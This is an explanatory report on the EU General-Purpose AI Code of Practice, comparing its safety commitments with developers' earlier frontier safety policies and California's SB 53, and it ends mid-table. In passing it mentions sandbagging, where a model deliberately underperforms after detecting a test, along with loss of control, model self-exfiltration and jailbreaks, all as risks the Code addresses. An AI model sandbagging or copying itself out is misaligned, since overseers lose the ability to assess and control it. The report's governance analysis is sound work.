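# Whether the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice changed frontier developers' safety practices

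## What the Code requires and who signed it

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary set of commitments that AI model developers can follow to meet their duties under the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the European Union's binding law on artificial intelligence. Independent experts drafted it in consultation with companies, academics and civil society groups, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which can do many kinds of tasks and be built into other companies' products. It has three chapters: Transparency, Copyright, and Safety and Security. The Safety and Security chapter applies only to the most capable models and addresses dangers such as biological weapons, large cyberattacks and humans losing control of an AI system. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft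 have signed the Code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Several signatories already had similar voluntary safety policies, which makes the Code's own effect hard to isolate.

### From the AI Act to the Code

The legal duties come from Articles 53 and 55 of the Act. Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), which draws on Commission guidance, these providers must prepare technical documentation, give companies that build on the model information about its abilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the model's training content. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, including by adversarial testing (organised attempts to find weaknesses and misuse), assess and reduce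 the systemic risks, document and report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

A model falls under Article 55 if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) or if the Commission designates it. The systemic risk it addresses must be specific to highly capable models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be one that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain" (the Act, quoted in Verfassungsblog 2025). Models released under an open licence are not exempt.

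Article 55 does not specify what level of risk is unacceptable, who should test models, or how soon developers must report an incident. Article 56 therefore requires the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises providers of general-purpose models, to encourage and facilitate codes of practice. According to *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, must ensure that such a code covers at least the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. European technical standards should eventually replace the codes, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* puts their adoption at August 2027 or later.

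### What a signature is worth

Signatories can use the Code to show the AI Office how they comply with the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the Code, enforcement against signatories will focus on whether they follow it. Developers that don't sign have the same legal duties but must show compliance another way. The Commission expects them to explain how their measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing those measures with the Code's in a gap analysis. They may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

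A signatory can withdraw at any time. A company can also opt out of a chapter, but it then loses the benefit of signing for the duties that chapter covers. The AI Office promised that it would at first treat signatories that had not yet put every measure in place as acting in good faith, and it gave the cybersecurity measures as an example of work that takes time. It will review the text at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any new version.

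Commentators differ on how far signing the Code protects a company in law. Both *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) and *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) say that companies that follow the Code receive a "presumption of conformity". In EU product law, this means the authority assumes that the product complies and has to show otherwise. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) takes the opposite view. Article 55(2) allows providers to rely on codes of practice to demonstrate compliance, but under Article 40(1) only harmonised standards published in the EU's Official Journal confer the presumption.

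The second reading fits the texts better. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, who drafted the safety chapter, wrote into its objectives that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". They had little choice, since a voluntary document cannot settle what a regulation requires. The difference matters little in practice as long as the Commission keeps its promise to check signatories against the Code. In a dispute, however, a company could lose despite having carried out every measure. Its signature would still carry some weight, because the Commission takes commitments under a code into account in enforcement, according to *The AI Act's GPAI Code*.

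### The ten commitments of the safety chapter

Commitment 1 requires each signatory to keep a Safety and Security Framework, a document that covers all of its models with systemic risk. The signatory must describe how it assesses and reduces these risks, set out its risk tiers, and list the protections it would need at each tier. It must forecast when it expects to have a model above the highest tier that any of its models has already reached. The forecast can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. The signatory must also describe whether and how governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to go ahead with a model.

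The company must reassess this Framework every 12 months from the release of its model, or earlier if it has reason to think the Framework is inadequate or that staff are not following it. Each reassessment must record every departure from the Framework since the previous reassessment, with the reasons. Any update needs a changelog.

Next comes the identification of risks (Commitment 2). Every signatory must consider the four specified systemic risks:

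- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents
- loss of control, meaning that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers

The developer must also look for risks beyond the four mandatory ones, starting from a broad list that runs from major accidents to threats to privacy, democratic processes and non-human welfare, but it decides for itself which of these are systemic. For each risk it identifies, it writes scenarios of how the harm could come about. The short mandatory list was disputed during the drafting. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* describes tension between those who wanted to concentrate on extreme dangers and those who wanted equal concern for fundamental rights. The final four risks touch on fundamental rights only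 slightly, under manipulation.

Commitment 3 requires the company to analyse each risk by collecting outside information (such as research literature and incident databases), evaluating the model, working out the pathways to harm, and estimating probability and severity. The estimate can be a number or a label such as "moderate". The testing requirements are stricter. Evaluators must try to draw out the model's full abilities at least as well as the relevant misusers could, and must guard against sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms because it has detected a test. The drafters considered at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations.

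Adequately qualified independent external evaluators must test the model in addition to the company's own testing, with two exceptions. A company doesn't need them if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. It may also go ahead without them if it searched early (for example, with a public call open for 20 business days), promptly notified the evaluators it identified, and still could not appoint anyone qualified. In that case, it must allow for the added uncertainty when it judges the risk. "Independent" means free of financial, operational and management dependence on the developer, which leaves open how to classify an evaluator that gets most of its income from developers' fees.

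In the summer of 2026, the AI Office was still working out how to assess evaluators' qualifications and independence. On 15 July it presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposed scoring system. The experts asked for clarifications, including on the criteria for financial and management independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, a workshop report of 21 October 2026. The report gives the AI Office's current views, which may change.

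External testing continues after release. The signatory must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of its model on the market, to the version with the fewest safeguards, and to the models' chains of thought (the written reasoning that precedes an answer) where these exist. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules of conduct, and it generally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

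Commitment 4 requires the company to decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. For each of the four specified risks, the company must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. It adds a safety margin for errors in testing and for safeguards that might fail. It may continue with development, release or use only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take measures such as adding protections, restricting the model or withdrawing it, and then assess the risks again.

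This is the strongest obligation in the chapter, and the company administers it alone. The company sets the tiers, runs or commissions the tests and judges the results, and it does not need the AI Office's approval to release a model. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain. They argued that because the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, the EU needs the capacity to verify claims about matters such as computing power and evaluation results.

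The chapter leaves companies fairly free to choose their safety mitigations (Commitment 5). A company might, for example, filter inputs and outputs, train a model to refuse certain requests, or release it to vetted users first. The chosen mitigations must be robust enough against deliberate attacks such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions.

Commitment 6, on security, is much more concrete. The signatory names the attackers it intends to protect its models against. These must include insiders and outside groups without state backing, which the glossary describes as groups of roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to EUR 1 million to spend. An appendix lists measures: a register of every device that holds a copy of the model's parameters, encryption in storage and transport, background checks, and sandboxes to reduce the risk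 of a model copying itself to outside systems. A company can replace a measure with another that achieves the same objective. The commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one whose parameters anyone can already download.

In the Model Report (Commitment 7), the company must justify to the AI Office in detail why a particular model's risks are acceptable, and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The report must include all relevant evaluation results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, any available reports by external evaluators, and an outline of how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months. Only national security law can justify redactions in the AI Office's copy. If the company later makes a deliberate change that materially weakens its justification, such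 as giving the model new tools, it must redo the full assessment and update the report before customers get the change.

Commitment 8 concerns the people who answer for all this. It received an interpretive study of its own, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which came out on 28 October 2026 and concentrates on Measure 8.1 because that is where the need for clarification is greatest. The measure divides the management of systemic risk into four responsibilities:

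| Responsibility | What it involves | Who would normally hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising the company's risk management | A committee of the board, such as a risk or audit committee, or another independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks of the models and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or product development |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the risk owners and checking on them, including through risk assessments | An executive such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or products |
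| Assurance | Telling the board whether the system is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help as appropriate |

The arrangement is meant to make the executive who wants to ship a model responsible for its risks, while someone with no stake in shipping it provides oversight and someone else checks whether that oversight works. The study relates the measures to best practice in other safety-critical industries and offers a checklist for implementing Measure 8.1. A company that adopts the arrangement in the table, as appropriate for its risks, is presumed to have fulfilled Measure 8.1, but this presumption does not extend to the AI Act. The rest of the commitment calls for adequate staff, money, information and computing power, and for a healthy risk culture. One indicator of such a culture is that the company does not retaliate against employees who report systemic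 risks to the authorities.

Commitment 9 sets fixed deadlines for reporting serious incidents. They run from when the company learns that its model was involved, and the company must report even if it has only a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm.

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
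| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or self-exfiltration of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

While the incident remains unresolved, the company updates its report at least every four weeks. It submits a final report, with a root cause analysis, within 60 days of the incident's resolution. A near miss, in which a serious incident could have happened but did not, needs no separate report, but it can require the company to revise its Framework or Model Report.

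Commitment 10 requires companies to keep detailed technical documentation for at least ten years after a model's release and give it to the AI Office on request. They must also publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports, but only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and they may remove sensitive commercial information or details that would weaken their safeguards. The full documents go to the AI Office under the Act's confidentiality rules. Outsiders therefore have to judge whether the Code changed a company's conduct largely from what the company chose to publish.

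### The exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models

Several of these duties are lighter for a model that is no more dangerous than one already on the market. To qualify, the company first needs a safe reference model. This can be one that has completed the full assessment and whose Model Report the AI Office has received, or one that was on the market before the chapter appeared in July 2025. The older model does not need to have gone through the Code's assessment, but the company must know enough about how it was built and how it behaves, and must have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

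The new model then has to match the reference model or score below it on all relevant light benchmarks, raise no materially different risk scenario, and have no known feature that would materially increase the risk. The company makes this comparison separately for each risk, so a model could qualify for biological weapons and fail for cyber offence. If a model qualifies for a risk, the company does not need external evaluators for that risk. If it qualifies for every risk, the company also does not have to update the Model Report every six months. Companies are also exempt from publishing a summary of the report for a similarly safe or safer model. If the reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or do everything it skipped.

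Smaller and cheaper versions of an existing model are the most likely to qualify. A new flagship seldom will, because companies market it as better than its predecessor.

### One model from training to release and after

Suppose a company starts training its first model with systemic risk in January 2027. During training it runs light, mostly automated evaluations at trigger points it chooses, perhaps each time the computing power used has doubled. On Monday 3 May it notifies the Commission, under Article 52 of the Act, that the model meets the threshold. It has four weeks, until 31 May, to give its Framework final internal approval, and five business days after that to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. If it planned to release the model in early June, the Framework would be due sooner, because approval must come at least two weeks before release.

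The developer spends June and July on the full assessment, which includes risk scenarios, internal and external evaluations, and risk estimates. In August its management decides that the risks are acceptable, and the developer releases the model on 1 September.

The Model Report is due by that day. If it isn't ready, and the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send an interim version with its reasons for proceeding and any material changes to the risk landscape. The full report is then due within 15 business days, by 22 September, when customers will have had the model for three weeks.

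On 1 December the company learns that its model was involved in a serious breach of a payroll firm's network. The initial incident report is due by 6 December and an intermediate one by 3 January 2028. If the company resolves the incident on 10 January, the final report is due by 10 March. Meanwhile, it must check whether the breach undermines its Framework or its case for the model's safety, and revise them if so.

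By 1 March 2028, six months after release, the company must send the AI Office an updated Model Report, unless the breach has already led it to send one. This applies only if the model is still among the company's most capable on the market. No update is required if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last report, or if the company is due to release a more capable model in less than a month. The yearly reassessment of the Framework would fall on 1 September 2028, unless the breach has led to an earlier one.

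### The signatories and the dates

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted about 26 companies among the first to sign, on 1 August 2025. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories: Microsoft, Google, Amazon, IBM, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral AI, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Almawave, Domyn, Fastweb, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. The Commission listed xAI separately, as a signatory of the safety chapter alone. xAI must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

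The list does not show which of the 21 signatories took on the safety chapter. Companies that neither have nor plan a model with systemic risk can choose whether to sign that chapter, and the Commission describes it as relevant only to a small number of providers. For most signatories, then, signing the Code probably has little to do with the chapter's ten commitments.

The duties in Articles 53 and 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has only been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can now demand information under Article 91, evaluate models itself under Article 92, and impose fines. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission sent its first formal requests on 29 August. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's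 *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). This extra time makes little difference for developers that release a new flagship every few months, because the models that matter most for safety all came after the cut-off.

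## What developers already did before July 2025

When the Commission published the Code, the largest developers had been writing their own safety policies for almost two years. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company tried it that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such policies, and four more joined later. These policies typically list the abilities that would make a model dangerous, the tests for them, and the protections the company will add if a model has them. The Code's Safety and Security Framework includes much of the same content.

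Observers disagreed about how much the Code added. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025) wrote in July that the safety chapter set a minimum standard that "goes far beyond current industry practices". Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, thought the earlier third draft drew largely on what companies were already doing. The companies' own documents give some support to both views.

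### The policies of early 2025

Twelve companies had published a frontier safety policy by March 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) checked each policy for nine elements. Six of the twelve (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere) later signed the Code, and xAI signed the safety chapter. The last column of the table counts only these seven.

| Element | Policies with it, of 12 | Of the 7 later signatories |
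|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 6 |
| Security for model weights | 11 | 7 |
| Protections on deployed models | 11 | 6 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 | 5 |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 4 |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | 5 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | 6 |
| Internal or external oversight | 10 | 6 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 | 7 |

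Five policies had all nine elements: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. Cohere's policy had three. Mistral and most of the smaller signatories are not among the twelve.

METR drew up the table's list of elements in 2024 from the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, then looked for the same elements in the policies of the other nine developers. The table therefore shows how far those nine had followed the first three, but it would omit any practice that all three lacked. METR recorded whether each element was present, not how demanding it was. Some entries record only intentions, and xAI's policy was still a draft.

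Lily Stelling and colleagues made a more detailed comparison in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (2025), a study hosted by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. For each measure under the sixteen systemic-risk commitments in the Code's third draft, they searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies, such as safety policies and model cards (developers' descriptions of a model's tests and limits), and copied any relevant passages. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies.

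This is good evidence that the drafters invented little, but weaker evidence that the practices were common. Five companies out of more than a dozen are a minority, and they may not be the same five for each measure. A relevant passage may also cover only part of a measure. Stelling and colleagues said they were not judging whether companies complied, and they took no position on whether the Code was right. Their study predates the final text, so it does not cover changes the drafters made after March.

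Both comparisons record what companies wrote, which can differ from what they did. Siméon Campos, who founded SaferAI, an organisation that advises governments and companies on AI risk management, gave two examples in an August 2025 talk, *The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025). By METR's count, Google and OpenAI both had rules on when to test their models. But Google released Gemini 2.5 well before publishing its system card (a longer kind of model card), and OpenAI released o3 to users as part of its Deep Research tool before publishing a card for o3. Campos could not tell whether Google's tests were late or only its system card.

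### Common practice: thresholds, security and conditions for stopping

The voluntary policies centred on capability thresholds. As quoted by METR, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set a threshold called CBRN-3 for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic would assess this by comparing what those people could achieve with the model to what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year. A higher threshold, CBRN-4, covered models that could help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states.

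Anthropic could have carried most of this over into a Framework under the Code. Both thresholds describe capabilities, as the Code's risk tiers must, and CBRN-4 could serve as the tier not yet reached. It is less clear that the thresholds are measurable. Anthropic can run the comparison as an experiment, but the policy does not put a number on "significantly".

Security commitments were even more widespread. All seven later signatories had said something about protecting model weights, the parameters that would let a thief run the model, though that does not show how much protection they promised. Campos reads the Code's security goal as requiring protection against every attacker short of a state, including insiders. That goes a little further than the text, which limits the size and budget of the outside groups it covers. He expects the requirement to improve security at many companies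 that were ignoring it. Anthropic had a security standard for its more dangerous models, ASL-3, but he points out that the company removed insider threats from the standard's scope ten days before releasing Claude Opus 4.

It is harder to say whether pre-set acceptance criteria predate the Code, because people mean different things by them. Henry Papadatos, in *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025), counts them among the Code's advances because companies will have to decide in advance which capabilities are unacceptable, instead of using their discretion around the time of release. But eight of the twelve policies already had conditions for halting deployment. OpenAI's policy, in the early version that METR used, allowed deployment only if a model's risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and further development only if that risk was "high" or lower.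 Meta committed to stop development if a model reached the critical threshold and the company could not mitigate the risk.

Campos thinks this part of the Code changes little because it mostly generalizes what companies were already doing. The important exception, in his view, is that the tiers must be measurable. Companies sometimes gave percentages for particular studies, but none systematically stated, for each of its risks, the test score at which it would stop. He also believes the Code rules out a provision in Anthropic's policy that let the company use interim safeguards when the planned ones weren't ready. That is doubtful, because the Code bars a company from proceeding while it judges a risk unacceptable, but does not bar interim protections that the company judges sufficient.

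CSET's finding that acceptable risk thresholds were "almost universally undefined" is consistent with this, because a capability threshold is different from a risk threshold. A company can say which abilities would trigger stronger protections without saying how large a chance of mass casualties it would accept. Hardly any developers had stated an acceptable level of risk, and METR noted that there was no agreed way to set one.

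The Code only partly closes this gap. It lets companies define tiers by capabilities alone and express risk estimates in words, so a company could comply with the text without stating a probability.

### Practised by a few: manipulation, scenarios and outside testing

The four specified systemic risks were all familiar, but almost no company covered all four. The next table compares METR's summary of eight policies with these risks. It counts automated AI research under loss of control because the Code's definition of that risk mentions models that create or improve other models on their own.

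| Policy, March 2025 | CBRN | Cyber offence | Loss of control | Harmful manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | No | Automated AI research | No |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Self-replication and AI research | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | AI research and deceptive models | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Advanced autonomy | No |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Automated AI research | No |
| xAI (draft) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
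| Cohere | No | Malware only | No | No |
| Meta | Chemical and biological | Yes | No | No |

METR found that only two of the twelve companies, OpenAI and Nvidia, covered harmful manipulation in their policies, and Nvidia has not signed the Code. OpenAI then dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks in its April 2025 policy revision. By July, none of the seven companies that later signed the Code had a policy that treated manipulation as a severe risk with its own threshold. If several of them added such a threshold soon afterwards, their earlier plans would not easily explain the change, so manipulation is one of the better places to look for an effect of the Code.

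Only one or two companies followed some other practices. xAI and Magic, an American start-up, relied heavily on numerical benchmarks in their policies, but most companies did not. The Code requires written scenarios of how each risk could lead to harm. Campos says that Meta, which later refused to sign the Code, was the only company to publicly describe the scenarios it worried about in its policy. The others referred vaguely to biological or cyber threats, so outsiders could not tell what their thresholds were based on. Campos also found that companies tested for risks they had picked beforehand and seldom reported the open-ended testing for other risks that the Code requires.

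Some developers voluntarily submitted their models for independent evaluation. In late 2024, the British and American government AI safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. Ten of the twelve policies mentioned some form of oversight, though METR's category includes internal boards as well as third parties.

An unsigned industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, describes the norm at the time as giving "select assessors" access to a model before or after release, under strict rules. Industry was using the paper to oppose a broader duty, so it had no reason to understate what companies already did. The Code makes outside testing the default, and a signatory without it must explain why to the AI Office. None of the company policies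 METR compared included a comparable binding rule.

### No precedent found: reports to a regulator and incident deadlines

The model card is a clear precedent for the Code's Model Report, as Papadatos and Campos both note. But a model card is a public document whose contents the company chooses, while the Code prescribes what the Model Report must contain and requires the company to send it to an authority that can fine it. The closest equivalent in a voluntary policy was probably Anthropic's promise to notify the US government if a model needed more than the company's basic level of protection. Such a notice would not have allowed an official to check Anthropic's reasoning.

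According to AI Frontiers, companies generally compared test results with capability thresholds without estimating the risk itself. Campos suspects that some laboratories made estimates internally but kept them private for fear of bad publicity. He would like developers to state, for example, that with certain safeguards in place, the chance of someone misusing a model to kill more than a thousand people is between 1 and 10 per cent. The public would probably not see such a figure under the Code, but the AI Office might.

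Fixed deadlines for reporting serious incidents have the least evidence of precedent. METR's nine elements include nothing on incidents, and neither CSET nor Papadatos names a company that had promised to report one to a government within a set number of days. METR built its list from only three early policies, so some company may have made such a promise, but doing so was not the norm.

Even for incident reporting, the Code could explain only part of any change. Article 55 of the AI Act already requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay, whether or not they sign the Code. The Code adds deadlines in days, a list of what reports must contain, and follow-up reports.

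### Best firm, average firm or the full set

CSET supports its claim that the Code goes "far beyond current industry practices" with assessments that found risk management lacking at "most, if not all" providers. One assessment found that fewer than half of the companies it reviewed reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. These findings describe the average firm, so they don't support CSET's conclusion that the Code's safety and security chapter is more rigorous than current best practices. Even if fewer than half of companies test for such dangers, some do, and the best of them may already be close to what the Code requires.

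The AI Frontiers article makes a stronger argument because it compares the Code with individual leading companies' policies. Papadatos points out that no existing policy comprehensively covered all four risks the Code specifies. Anthropic's policy did not cover manipulation or manage cyber risks comprehensively, and Meta's omitted loss of control. He also lists risk modelling, risk estimates, outside evaluators and incident reports as advances. METR's summary supports his point about the risks.

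Several leading companies were already publishing their safety policies in full, which is more public disclosure than the Code requires. The Code requires companies to publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only under certain conditions, and CSET criticises the chapter for this limit. Papadatos overstates the requirement when he writes that companies must publish these summaries, which he treats as a significant improvement.

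He also acknowledges weaknesses. Companies still choose their own risk levels, and, as he reads the AI Act, the Code does not cover models that a company uses only internally. He gave feedback while the Code was being drafted. Campos and Stelling both commented on his article before publication, so the three are not independent sources, although Campos took a different view on acceptance criteria.

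The view that the Code mostly codifies existing practice is based on what the best firms did and on the main headings of the text. Marcus, for the Ada Lovelace Institute, said that the third draft drew on companies' existing practices and on voluntary international commitments they should already have been keeping. She saw value in turning these into a common standard, but expected the Code to be more of a compliance tool for now than a means of "robustly raising the bar". The final text might have changed her mind on some points.

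*From Code to Compliance* (2025), which Ema Prović wrote with Lisa Soder of the think tank Interface, takes a middle position on the final text. It argues that the Framework duty mirrors the policies of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic but is more specific, for instance in requiring thresholds set in advance. More generally, it argues that the Code formalises international norms and gives them legal weight, so that it differs less in what companies must do than in how they must do it and who can enforce it. Prović works at the AI Office, which has an interest in presenting the Code as both familiar and effective. The documents nevertheless support this reading for most of the chapter, although thresholds are a weak example because most of the policies already had them.

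There was no single best firm to use for comparison. Campos observed that companies had each picked different practices and that none was ahead on every point. For example, one had a policy on persuasion that another lacked, and one described its scenarios while another gave more detailed thresholds. Nearly every measure could therefore have a precedent at some company, even though every company still had something to add. This fits the finding of Stelling and colleagues and the AI Frontiers argument equally well. On paper, even the leading developers had gaps to fill to meet the Code, though fairly few, while companies without a policy had nearly everything to do.

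### How the drafters used existing practice, and what they softened

In the opening statement to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs listed "industry best practice" and providers' experience among their sources for the draft, along with research and international approaches. They had also held workshops with the companies.

The Code's final text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, defines its standards partly by reference to the companies it applies to. "Best practice" means whatever providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best way to assess and reduce those risks. "State of the art" means the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. Many duties require only "appropriate" measures, for which best practice can be enough, but model evaluations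 must be at least state of the art. The AI Office could therefore come to expect all companies to use a testing method that one of them developed, without any change to the text.

Earlier drafts were more demanding in several places. The industry paper on the second draft objected to some requirements that are weaker in the final version.

| Second draft, as the industry paper describes it | Final text |
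|---|---|
| A specific percentage of engineering hours | Adequate staffing and engineering budgets |
| Reports on the Framework's adequacy and the company's adherence every six months | A Framework assessment every 12 months, or sooner if there is cause |
| "Non-restrictive" access for external evaluators on request | "Adequate" access, with security and confidentiality conditions |
| Prescribed protections for model weights | Listed protections, which a company can replace with others that achieve the same objective |

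The table spans two rounds of drafting and relies on an opponent's description of the second draft. It does not show that this paper, or lobbying in general, caused the changes. The drafters had received 336 submissions on the second draft alone. The industry also did not get everything it wanted, as companies must still update the Model Reports of their most capable models every six months, unless an exception applies.

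The drafters had already made part of this retreat in the third draft, where they removed the key performance indicators (numerical or otherwise checkable targets attached to the measures) and said the final version would not have any. Marcus found the third draft's safeguards "considerably diluted" compared with the first draft's, with a narrower range of risks and weaker protection for whistleblowers.

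The external evaluation requirement changed between drafts. The first draft called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office and outside evaluators, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft*. Marcus thought the third draft made it harder for companies to exempt themselves than the second had. Interface asked the drafters to make third-party assessment the default, with an exemption only if a company had searched for four weeks and found nobody qualified. The final text comes close to this, giving a search of 20 business days, or four weeks, as an example. But it also exempts similarly safe or safer models, which is a broader exemption than Interface wanted.

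Between the third draft and the final version, the drafters cut the commitments for models with systemic risk from sixteen to ten, partly by rearranging them. For example, risk assessment throughout a model's life had its own commitment in the third draft but became a measure under the first commitment in the final version. But IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports that members of the European Parliament objected to "significant changes on the final draft" made without consulting them, while most providers had reportedly seen the full text. It also quotes the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, which found the safety measures streamlined but the Code as a whole still too prescriptive.

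That last round weakened the text most clearly on whistleblowers. The third draft still had a separate commitment not to retaliate against workers who reported systemic risks to the authorities. Prović and Soder write that the final text only refers to the EU's existing whistleblower directive, which would probably not protect employees in the United States. They slightly understate what remains, because the text also lists non-retaliation and yearly information for staff as signs of a healthy risk culture, but these are only examples, and a company can promote such a culture in other ways. The drafters considered current legal protection inadequate. In their statement accompanying the final chapter, they recommended that the AI Office set up its own channel for AI whistleblowers, with anonymous communication and the same rights that national reporting channels provide.

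## Separating the Code's effect from California's law and companies' own plans

A signatory that tightened its safety practices after July 2025 may have had reasons unrelated to the Code. California's governor approved SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, less than twelve weeks after the Commission published the Code, and the law overlaps with much of it. Companies also had their own safety policies. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) notes that by 13 August 2025, the developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had each decided that their model might have reached a biological risk threshold, which the company had set itself, and had added protections. They would probably have added these protections that summer even without the Code, because their models had become more capable.

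### Four questions to ask of each change

Four questions help to sort the changes that the Code may explain from the rest:

- Was the practice absent before?
- Does it match wording found only in the Code?
- Does the timing fit?
- Did the company's conduct change, or only a document?

A practice that matches the Code may predate it. The Code bars signatories from storing or analysing outside evaluators' test data without permission, and Anthropic gives evaluators access under settings that retain none of it. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found this arrangement consistent with what it had recorded in the July 2025 edition of its index, so Anthropic probably didn't adopt it because of the Code. A company may also have followed a practice for years without publishing it, as Campos suspects some did with risk estimates.

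SB 53 does not mention harmful manipulation, safety margins, "similarly safe or safer" models or forecasts of when a company will pass its highest risk tier, so a company that uses these terms has probably read the Code. Their use indicates the document's intended audience, which is weaker evidence of the Code's effect than a change in how the company tests or releases models. Terms that the Code's drafters took from companies' older policies, such as capability thresholds, are not evidence of its effect.

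Judging by timing, changes made between 10 July and 29 September 2025 are the easiest to credit to the Code, because SB 53 was still a bill, although companies could anticipate it. In the last three months of 2025, preparing for California's law would have looked much like preparing for the Code. After 2 August 2026, a change may be due more to the Commission's new enforcement powers than to the text of the Code. Companies could also have adapted early, because the drafts were public. METR based a version of its model framework on the third draft in April 2025. If companies also worked from the drafts, a comparison that starts in July 2025 misses part of the Code's effect.

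A company can easily add a paragraph about manipulation to its policy, but holding back a model because it failed a manipulation test could be very expensive. Evidence of conduct, such as outside evaluators' reports, restricted or delayed releases, and incident reports submitted on time, therefore counts for more than policy wording.

A change that passes all four tests could still be due to Article 55 of the AI Act. Meta is a useful comparison because it has the same duties under the Act but refused to sign the Code. If Meta made the same change, the law or a general industry trend is the more likely cause. If only signatories made it, the Code becomes a more plausible cause. The comparison covers too few companies to be a statistical test. In their statement on the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs of the drafting groups wrote that they had assumed only 5 to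 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties.

### The Code and SB 53, duty by duty

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) finds that the major developers had already made publishing safety frameworks an industry best practice. The legislature judged that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail, and it made reporting mandatory. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

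| Duty | The Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Signatories whose models used more than 10^25 operations in training, or that the Commission designates | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only if the company and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million the year before |
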